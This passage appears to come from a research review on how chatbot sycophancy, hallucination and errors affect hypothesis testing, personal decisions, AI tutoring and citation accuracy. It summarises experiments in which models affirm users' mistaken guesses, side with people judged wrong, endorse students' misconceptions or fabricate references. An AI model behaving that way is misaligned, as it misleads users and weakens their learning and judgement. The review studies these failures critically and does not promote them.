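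Baumann and colleagues tested more sophisticated corrections of this kind. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false-positive rate at 30% to 38%. One correction method cut this to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with replacing labels. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, but a sample that small will also miss many real effects.

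With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used a model. A researcher who can collect that many labels may not need model annotation for a single comparison. But with very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels can reduce the overall risk. All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so if the coders misunderstand a category in the same way, the corrected estimate will contain their mistake.

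## Experiments with people: how an agreeable model affects the testing of ideas

A researcher who discusses a hypothesis with a chatbot gets part of the evidence from the conversation, and so lacks the independence of human coders, who can correct a model's labels because they judge the texts without its help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how relying on such evidence can make someone more certain of a wrong idea even if every example the chatbot gives is true.

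### How true examples can mislead

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two hypotheses, A and B. A is true, but on the evidence so far each person gives it a probability of only 30%. Each new case is either *x* or *y*, and 75% of cases are *x* if A is true, compared with 25% if B is true. Each person tells a chatbot which hypothesis they have in mind and asks for an example. Batista and Griffiths assume that people name hypotheses in proportion to their belief, so 300 name A and 700 name B.

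An unbiased chatbot draws a case from the real world, where 75% of cases are *x*, regardless of what they named. By Bayes' theorem, seeing *x* raises a person's belief in A from 30% to 56%, and seeing *y* lowers it to 12.5%. Average belief in A therefore rises to 45% after one example and approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

In this theory, a sycophantic chatbot draws each example from the hypothesis that the person named. People who named A see *x* 75% of the time and those who named B see it 25% of the time, so 400 people see *x* and 600 see *y*. Average belief in A is then 0.4 × 56.25% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 30%, the same as at the start.

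The same thing happens with any set of hypotheses. The average belief in a hypothesis *h* after one example is

Σ over *d* of *q*(*d*) × p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) / p(*d*)

Here *p*(*d*) is how often people expect to see example *d*, given what they believe, and *q*(*d*) is how often the chatbot shows it. If the chatbot draws examples from the hypotheses people name, *q*(*d*) equals *p*(*d*). The two cancel, and the remaining terms sum to *p*(*h*), the belief people began with.

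Individuals still grow more certain. Someone who names B and sticks to it will see about three *y*s for every *x*, and eight examples in that proportion raise their belief in B from 70% to 99.5%. In the long run everyone becomes sure, about 700 people of B and 300 of A, while the average belief in A stays at 30%.

This requires only that people treat the examples as a fair sample, not that they are vain or prone to wishful thinking. The assumption about which hypotheses they name is also generous. If everyone named the likelier hypothesis, B, average belief in A would fall to about 23% after the first example.

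Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them from it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated perfectly rational users who began undecided, and counted how many became 99% sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds. A chatbot that could choose which facts to report, but could report only true ones, raised that number even when just one reply in ten was sycophantic. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled less often, but still more often than by an impartial chatbot. These users seemed to find selected facts harder to detect than invented ones.

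### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They recruited 557 people online and told them that a hidden rule determined sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them a new sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by 2".

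The researchers varied only the model's instructions. The table shows the share of people whose last guess was right and the average change in confidence between the first round and the third. (The paper gives the confidence result for the enthusiastic chatbot only in a graph.)

| Instruction to GPT-5.1 | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
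| Show sequences that break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% | – |
| Show sequences that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the game, with no advice on sequences (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The gap was 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34), so chance is a very unlikely explanation, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison in advance.

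The default chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points, but its failure to lower confidence is more striking. Its users usually ended with a wrong guess and slightly more confidence in it. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they learned that their first guess was doubtful.

Some of the predictions about discovery failed or were only weakly supported. The theory implies that people should do worse with sequences that fit their guess than with sequences that break it. They did, by 5.7 points, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14). People using the default chatbot did worse than those using the disconfirming one (*p* = 0.043), in a test that checked only for a difference in the predicted direction. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but their margin for equivalence was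 11.9 points, wider than the 8.2-point gap they treat as a real difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots. The predictions about confidence had much stronger support. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

More people also dropped out with random sequences, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% with confirming sequences. If those who left were stuck, the random condition looks better than it should, but this cannot explain the main result. Even if 16% of the random group had also given no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%.

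### Sycophancy or badly chosen examples?

Batista and Griffiths attribute the default chatbot's poor result to sycophancy, because its effects resembled those of the chatbot they had told to confirm people's guesses. But a model could show unhelpful sequences without being influenced by the user. Asked to continue a game that begins with 2-4-6, it might offer 8-10-12 because that is the obvious next sequence. This would fit the guess "increases by 2" even if the model had not been given the guess.

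The experiment did not include a default chatbot that chose its sequences before receiving the guess, which could have separated the two explanations. If eagerness to please were the main problem, telling the model to make people feel intelligent and correct should have led fewer people to find the rule. Instead, twice as many found it with this enthusiastic chatbot as with the default one. With about 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that flattery was to blame. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes, including preference training and the model interpreting a request for help as a request for verification.

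Disagreement did not solve the problem either. One of the disconfirming sequences for "increases by 2" was 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still fits "even numbers in equal steps". A random sequence such as 14-2-30 rules out both. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a counterexample may therefore end up with a slightly broader version of the same mistake. Cases chosen without reference to the hypothesis are a better test.

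The harm to the person relying on the examples is the same whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause, because telling a model not to flatter the user may not improve its choice of evidence.

### Personal conflicts and political opinions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026) studied situations that, unlike number sequences, carry emotional weight, because people want to hear that they behaved well. They first compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of the figures for the three collections of prompts: 48% for general requests for advice, 51% for posts on a Reddit forum and 47% for descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. Human advisers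 endorsed the action in 39% of the general requests.

Cheng and colleagues selected Reddit posts in which the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of affirmation was zero by design. The Reddit figure therefore shows that models often side with people whom a crowd has judged to be wrong, but not how often an ordinary friend would do the same.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the endorsing version on seven-point scales.

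| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, in the most realistic setting. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label changed its effect on these judgements, although people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI.

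These experiments compare endorsement with criticism, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from the agreeable reply and how much from the critical one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one.

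Political opinions show a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. For someone testing an idea, the most useful finding is that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the theory of Batista and Griffiths, in which the harm comes from selected evidence.

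The effect on self-assessment may not last, or may depend on the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Compared with people who used a neutral chatbot, those who used a sycophantic one felt no more certain of their views and did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person.

### When agreeable advice still improves decisions

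The strongest evidence against a general claim of harm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including estimating a tax bill, updating a probability and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes or decided straight away. The second group shows what people decide without AI, a comparison that the experiments on conflicts lacked.

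The standard chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it shrank the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. It also reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

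When the instructions made the chatbot more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77%. The extra agreement cancelled the benefit of the advice, leaving the two groups' decisions about as far apart as those of people who had used no chatbot.

The results probably differ from those of the number game because the chatbot had useful knowledge to offer. A chatbot that can calculate a tax bill can help even if it agrees too readily, and 38% of its points still went against the user. In the number game, people could learn only from the sequences. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also correct for the slant they have come to expect, which fits their finding that frequent users of AI benefited more. This does not contradict the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, because a correction that works on average can still leave a few people badly misled.

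Whether talking to a model helps a researcher depends on the question. A model can supply the standard objections to a common research design, so the conversation may help on balance. But the model usually does not know whether a new hypothesis is true, and its examples may then reflect little more than how the researcher described the idea.

### Why users' approval is a weak check

People often mistake a chatbot's agreement for objectivity. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same source again. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased.

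Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6% when asked which they would most like to continue with. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

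In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared people's ratings of a model with its accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and had a simulated user argue against its answers to factual questions. With a prompt to put accuracy first, the model ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% with no special prompt. Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with the same versions of the model. On five-point scales, they gave the accuracy-first version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, and the version with no special prompt 4.26 and 4.41.

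These ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and participants had no chance to reward accuracy. Participants may have rated the accurate version lower because it was less pleasant. But a developer who had only the ratings would have chosen the version that abandoned more correct answers. OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 GPT-4o update also relied on users' approval.

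The preference for agreement has limits. Naveed and Fain found that two versions instructed to be more agreeable scored no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Current models may already be about as agreeable as people want, so user ratings may not push developers to make them more agreeable, but the ratings also give developers little reason to make them more critical.

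Ratings are also poor at detecting missing evidence. Users can mark a chatbot down for a false statement or a rude tone, but not for a counterexample it never showed them. The people who used the default chatbot in the number game had no way of knowing that random sequences would have helped them more.

### Hypotheses and drafts in research

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to research work, reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted faults such as unbalanced data. Each student used one chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and another that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

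One student suggested a mistaken idea to the agreeable chatbot, received code unrelated to the real fault, and spent several rounds trying to make that code run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Correction did not always work either, as another student dismissed a chatbot's correct diagnosis and later rated the chatbot lower for reliability because of it.

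The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference related to agreement. However, Bo and colleagues built the agreeable chatbot to endorse errors, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary models.

The evidence of harm is weaker for drafts. Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about an order and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them after feedback from one version of the chatbot. The final quality did not differ detectably between versions, although people added about 15 words on average with the accurate version and about 9 with the ordinary one. Another model graded the emails. A short complaint also leaves little room for improvement and rarely contains the kind of unnoticed flaw in argument that a thesis chapter can have.

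None of these experiments tested experts working in their own field. The participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, and their conversations usually lasted minutes. A researcher has more background knowledge, more time and colleagues who may object later. But a researcher may be far more attached to a hypothesis than a participant is to a guess about three numbers.

Expertise probably helps, but a related study suggests that it does not protect people fully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment measured deference to a machine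 rather than sycophancy, because the suggestions did not depend on what the radiologists thought. Sycophancy could be harder for an expert to resist, because the expert already believes the wrong answer.

The way evidence is selected is the part most likely to carry over, because the mathematics applies to anyone who mistakes chosen examples for a fair sample. A historian who asks a chatbot for cases in which famine led to revolt will get cases of revolt, however many famines passed quietly. It would be better to ask for a list of famines in a given region and period before mentioning revolt. The historian could then check the list against a reference work and look up what followed each famine. No experiment has yet tested this procedure with researchers, but it copies what distinguished the most successful condition in the number game, where people's guesses had no influence on which examples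 they saw.

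## Experiments with students: what trials of AI tutoring show

A historian can check a chatbot's list of famines against a reference work, but students new to a subject often can't tell which of a tutor's statements need checking. Several research teams have planted errors in tutoring software to find out how often learners notice them and how the errors affect learning.

### Planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning introductory statistics with a chatbot that made specific factual errors. The learners also had a textbook, search engines and a button for reporting problems, which they were paid a small amount to use. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release about the study, the 177 learners had on average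 about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Learners who knew less about statistics lost more. Some learners checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which gives a beginner little protection. Others assumed the chatbot was more reliable than they were. The scores come from practice problems rather than a later exam, and the study was not fully randomised. However, Li and colleagues also conclude that undetected errors harmed learning.

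A randomised trial by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave a very different result. The 252 learners solved 12 mathematics problems. Three groups got feedback from a model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages, and a fourth group got no feedback. Learners whose messages all contained errors improved significantly more than those with no feedback, as did learners whose messages contained no errors. Steinbach and colleagues reported no such advantage when half the messages contained errors.

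They suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about it. A tutor that is right half the time is harder to dismiss, which could explain the weaker result for the group that had one, but the difference could also be due to chance. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not detectably change how much the errors affected learning.

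The kind of error may also matter. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues compared correct explanations with ones that contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from the faulty explanations than from the correct ones, but more than from seeing only the right answer. An explanation with a sound method can still teach that method when the arithmetic is wrong, whereas the statistics chatbot's errors concerned the topic itself. This is a conjecture, because the studies also differ in other ways.

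*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to help learners deal with chatbot errors. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. A constant warning doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so learners may discount correct answers too.

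An AI tutor can be useful even when students know it makes mistakes. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), researchers told 165 physics students that an AI "Peer" could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. Students who discussed their misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher on a later test than a control group that had discussed the history of physics. This comparison measures the effect of the whole exercise and can't isolate the effect of the warning.

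### Errors in ordinary lessons

Errors can be common when students use AI tutors in real lessons. Researchers at the University of Wollongong recorded law students' conversations with a chatbot that gave feedback on their answers. When the questions described a legal problem, between 40% and 54% of conversations contained some wrong or misleading feedback. With simpler short-answer questions, the share was between 6% and 27%.

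A tutor can also fail by overlooking a student's mistake. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) reports on children who talked to Google's model while programming in Scratch, a visual language for beginners. Across 1,170 coded cases from classrooms, the tutor correctly identified a mistake in 12.9%, hinted at one in 2.8% and missed one in 31.7%. It missed about two thirds of the mistakes the researchers found.

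Students may not hold such failures against the tutor. Computer science students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) usually explained away or played down a tutor's mistakes, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected them. One student wrote that a program removed non-string variables, when in fact it removed string variables. The AI tutor accepted the answer, and the student discovered the mistake only on reading the sample answers.

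It is hard to tell from a transcript why a tutor accepted a wrong answer. *EduWild* (2026), an analysis of 900 real conversations with classroom chatbots, puts failing to notice a mistake and affirming a wrong answer in the same category. If a student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and the tutor replies "Exactly right", the tutor may have made its own error or deferred to the student.

Students who know more seem to use AI more critically. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 318 university students access to GPT-4o while they studied Python or game theory. Of the 158 game theory students with access, 47 mainly copied the model's answers, 24 mainly corrected its errors and 7 mainly checked its replies. Most of the others either tried problems before asking the model or did not use it. With each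 step up in prior knowledge, from low to middle to high, students were 16 percentage points more likely to try problems first, check replies or correct errors.

These more active students also did better in an exam without AI. But they chose how to use the model, so their scores may reflect ability or motivation rather than the way they used it. Compared with the control group, students with access became less worried about inaccurate answers. This may have been reasonable for Python, because GPT-4o got nearly every assignment problem right.

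### Learning with AI overall

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a trial of GPT-4 by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. As Fan reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students with unrestricted access scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam.

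Fan also describes trials by Liu and colleagues and by Barcaui in which AI users later did worse. Other experiments have found gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ChatGPT. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught adults to turn word problems into equations, and compared written explanations with a tutor that asked guiding questions. The table shows results on tests taken without AI, in standard deviations (SD) where the study gives them.

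| Trial | People | AI assistance | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | about 1,000 | GPT-4, unrestricted | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | same trial | GPT-4, hints only | no detectable loss |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | AI help with problems | about 0.42 SD lower |
| Barcaui | 120 | unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 0.28 SD higher at once, 0.21 SD after a week |
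| Asher and colleagues | 400 | tutor that asks questions | 0.24 SD higher than explanations |

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 24 estimates from 14 other studies. They first combined the estimates within each study, so that studies with many outcomes would not dominate the average. The average effect was 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. An effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Fan cites another analysis, of mathematics education, with an average effect of 0.42 SD, though with signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published.

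An average across these trials combines very different comparisons. Contractor and Reyes point out that many experiments test specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots, and some compare AI with active teaching instead of ordinary study. Some trials also let students decide how long to work, so a lower score may mean only that the students stopped sooner.

The losses seem to come mainly from students having AI do the work for them. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes found that the few students who had ChatGPT do their work submitted essays rated 1.5 SD above the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control group's. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly assigned some learners to be steered away from this kind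 of use, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of them, this raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD.

The 17% loss in the GPT-4 trial is poor evidence that hallucination or sycophancy reduces learning. Even a tutor that never made mistakes or flattered students could cause this kind of loss, because students can copy a correct solution without learning from it.

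### StudentBench: a comparison with human tutors

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Students took a 27-question test of either quantitative or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. Random assignment determined whether they then spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, with one of 13 AI tutors by text, or watching unrelated educational videos. Afterward, they took a second test with different questions of the same type, which neither the human nor the AI tutors had seen. The analysis covers 2,383 students.

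AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or about one and a half to two extra questions. The average gain with an AI tutor was 0.58 points lower than with a human one.

An imprecise study can miss a large difference between two methods, so finding a small one does not by itself show that they are equally good. An equivalence test checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a chosen margin. Northcutt and colleagues used a margin of 0.25 SD in either direction, or 4.09 points. The 90% confidence interval ran from 2.18 points in favour of human tutors to 1.03 points in favour of AI, so the result met the criterion for equivalence.

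The margin is generous because an AI tutor could have provided less than half of human tutoring's roughly 6.7-point benefit over the videos and still counted as equivalent. The interval is more informative, since it suggests that AI tutors lost at most about a third of that benefit. Equivalence also held for the quantitative section alone but not for the verbal section, where the average was higher with human tutors than with AI tutors in all three topic areas.

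Two further details call for caution. The equivalence test accounted for students who shared a tutor, which left only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the comparison contains. Such a low number suggests that the human average depends heavily on a few tutors. Northcutt and colleagues also excluded incomplete sessions, so a student who gave up on a bad tutor would not have lowered that tutor's score.

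### Why errors need not show up in average scores

Leading models went along with a student's misconception in about one in seven replies in the EduFrameTrap test described earlier. Yet students in StudentBench learned about as much from models as from people. Several explanations could account for both results.

Students may seldom argue with an AI tutor, which would leave it few occasions to give in to them. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. When students got something wrong during a session, they used the tutor only 17% of the time, and they asked or reasoned about mathematics in only about one message in seven. The gains were also small, at 0.06–0.08 SD a year on standardised tests. Students preparing for the GRE may argue more. Northcutt and colleagues have released their data, so researchers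 could count how often students defended a wrong answer and see how the tutor responded.

AI tutors in trials also often have help that a chatbot in ordinary use lacks. Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the correct equation and an explanation of it, and participants resolved 64% of their errors in the conversation. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), the AI's task was to correct a particular misconception about psychology. People's average belief in it was 51 afterwards, compared with 86 after a neutral chat with an AI, though the researchers measured this immediately after the conversation.

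*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which students resolved 95.4% of misconceptions with Google's LearnLM, 94.9% with human tutors and 86.8% with prewritten hints. Experts supervised the model, so the result does not show how it would have performed alone. The measure was also lenient, since one correct answer to any follow-up question counted as success.

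Northcutt and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts, so careful prompting cannot explain much of the StudentBench result. But the tutors received a list of the student's mistakes, and the students had just seen their marked test, so both knew from the start which answers were wrong. When a student brings a chatbot a misconception that no one has marked as wrong, neither starts with this information.

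The most convincing explanation is that rare errors barely change average scores. In the statistics experiment, an error by the chatbot lowered accuracy on the practice problems by about 35 percentage points. If a tutor makes such an error on 2% of problems, the average score falls by only 0.7 percentage points. Giving in to students could have an equally small effect. If students defend a misconception on 5% of topics and the tutor gives in one time in seven, it will endorse a mistake on about 0.7% of topics. StudentBench could not reliably detect differences that small, although each error could matter to the student who received it.

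Comparing AI tutors with human tutors also hides some errors. Human tutors make mistakes and leave others uncorrected, so an AI tutor can match them without being reliable.

The material and the timing probably helped as well. The quantitative GRE covers school mathematics, which leading models handle well, so the result is weak evidence about a seminar on a specialised subject. The second test came straight after the tutoring and covered many topics, so one new misconception might have made a student miss at most one question. Results can also change after a longer delay. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, about half of the gain in percentage points remained after a week, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the gain had shrunk.

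### Separating the three weaknesses

Most of these trials do not isolate the effects of hallucination, sycophancy or non-determinism. They compare students who have an AI tutor with students who do not, so the result combines the effects of the tutor's errors and excessive agreement with those of its explanations, patience and speed. A gain shows that the benefits outweighed the harms on average, but not how large the harms were.

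The experiments with planted errors come closest to isolating hallucination. The machine-learning experiment by Bo and colleagues, described in the last section, comes closest for sycophancy. It also measured what students believed. The 24 students rated 12 statements about the task from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after using each chatbot. Their wrong beliefs weakened significantly with the correcting chatbot but not with the agreeable one.

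After adjusting for initial beliefs, Bo and colleagues found that the agreeable chatbot left students less confident in correct statements and less doubtful of false ones. The effect was smaller among frequent chatbot users. However, the number of correct beliefs did not differ detectably between the two versions. The study did not test students again later, so it is unclear whether the misconceptions would have lasted.

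A better trial of sycophancy would randomly assign students at the moment they object to a correct explanation. Every student would have the same tutor until then, when it would either repeat its answer with a new explanation or agree with the student. The students in the two groups would be equally likely to be stubborn or confused, which is not true when researchers compare students who argued with students who did not. A test some weeks later, using new problems on the same idea, would show whether the tutor's reply had a lasting effect.

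Trials of hallucination must also assign errors to students at random. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom system that made a chatbot's replies fluent but wrong when a pupil had given it poor instructions. This gives pupils a reason to improve their instructions, but pupils who wrote worse instructions saw more errors. Comparing their later scores could not separate the effect of the errors from differences between the pupils.

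To study non-determinism, researchers could give all students in one group the same stored explanation of each topic and generate a new one for each student in another group. If the stored explanations were a random sample of what the model produces, average accuracy would be the same in both groups over many topics. Any extra spread in the second group's scores would then come from variation in the model's answers.

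Trials of AI tutoring need many students if the effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups, researchers need about 1,570 students in each group. Testing each student on several topics, with a different version of the tutor for each topic, would reduce that number.

Because models are non-deterministic, researchers could also study the effects of errors without planting them. Suppose a course platform sends a model the same prompt for every student, such as a request to explain p-values, and the model gives a wrong explanation in 3% of runs. Students then receive the wrong explanation at random. Researchers could find those students in the platform's records and compare their later answers on that topic with everyone else's.

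## Audits of published papers: how many references do not exist

The effects of chatbot errors are hard to trace because most conversations leave no public record, but anyone can check whether a work cited in a paper exists. In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. An audit published in *The Lancet* the same month found a far lower rate in biomedical papers.

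### Counting the excess over earlier years

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where authors post papers without waiting for peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

A program looked up each title in an index of scholarly works and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired garbled titles, and a second lookup left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a Google Scholar search. A reference counted as valid if the search found the work itself or several papers citing the same title.

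A reference to a real work can go unmatched because the work is obscure or because the program misread the title. The rate of such failures was fairly stable until late 2022, before language models were in wide use, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise above that rate as fabricated. If, for example, 800 of every 100,000 references went unmatched before 2023 and 1,070 do now, the estimate is 270 fabricated references per 100,000, or 0.27%, although nobody knows which of the 1,070 are fabricated. The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

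| Collection | Main fields | Fabricated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central supplies almost two thirds of the monthly total, so the annual estimate depends heavily on the 10% sample. It also assumes that the trends up to August continued until December.

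The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. It came mostly from papers with a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

Comparing each collection with its own past removes any error that stays constant. But if authors now cite more new or poorly indexed works than they did in 2022, the method counts the extra unmatched references as hallucinations. Two findings support attributing the rise to language models. The rise appeared in all four collections, although their references came from different kinds of files. The rate was also higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The second finding is weaker evidence, because fields that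 adopted language models quickly may also cite more new work.

### Who makes the errors and who gets the credit

To study the people involved, Zhao and colleagues estimated the probability that each unmatched reference was hallucinated. In the example above, that probability would be 270/1,070, or about 25%. They then compared the papers containing these references with others from the same field and period.

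Last authors, who in many fields are the senior researchers, had usually published less if their papers contained hallucinated references. By 2022, they had 62% fewer publications than the comparison group on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of hallucinated references.

By 2025, these authors were publishing almost as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models may let inexperienced or careless researchers produce many more papers. But people who were new to research in 2022 would probably have published more by 2025 anyway, so the change is weak evidence about the effect of models.

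A prominent author's name does not show that a reference is real. On arXiv, the names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any known author, but the names that did match belonged to people with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the authors of comparable real references. The share of male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher.

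The valid references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that models steer credit towards famous researchers even when the references are real. But someone new to a field might cite its best-known names without help from a model.

### The *Lancet* audit

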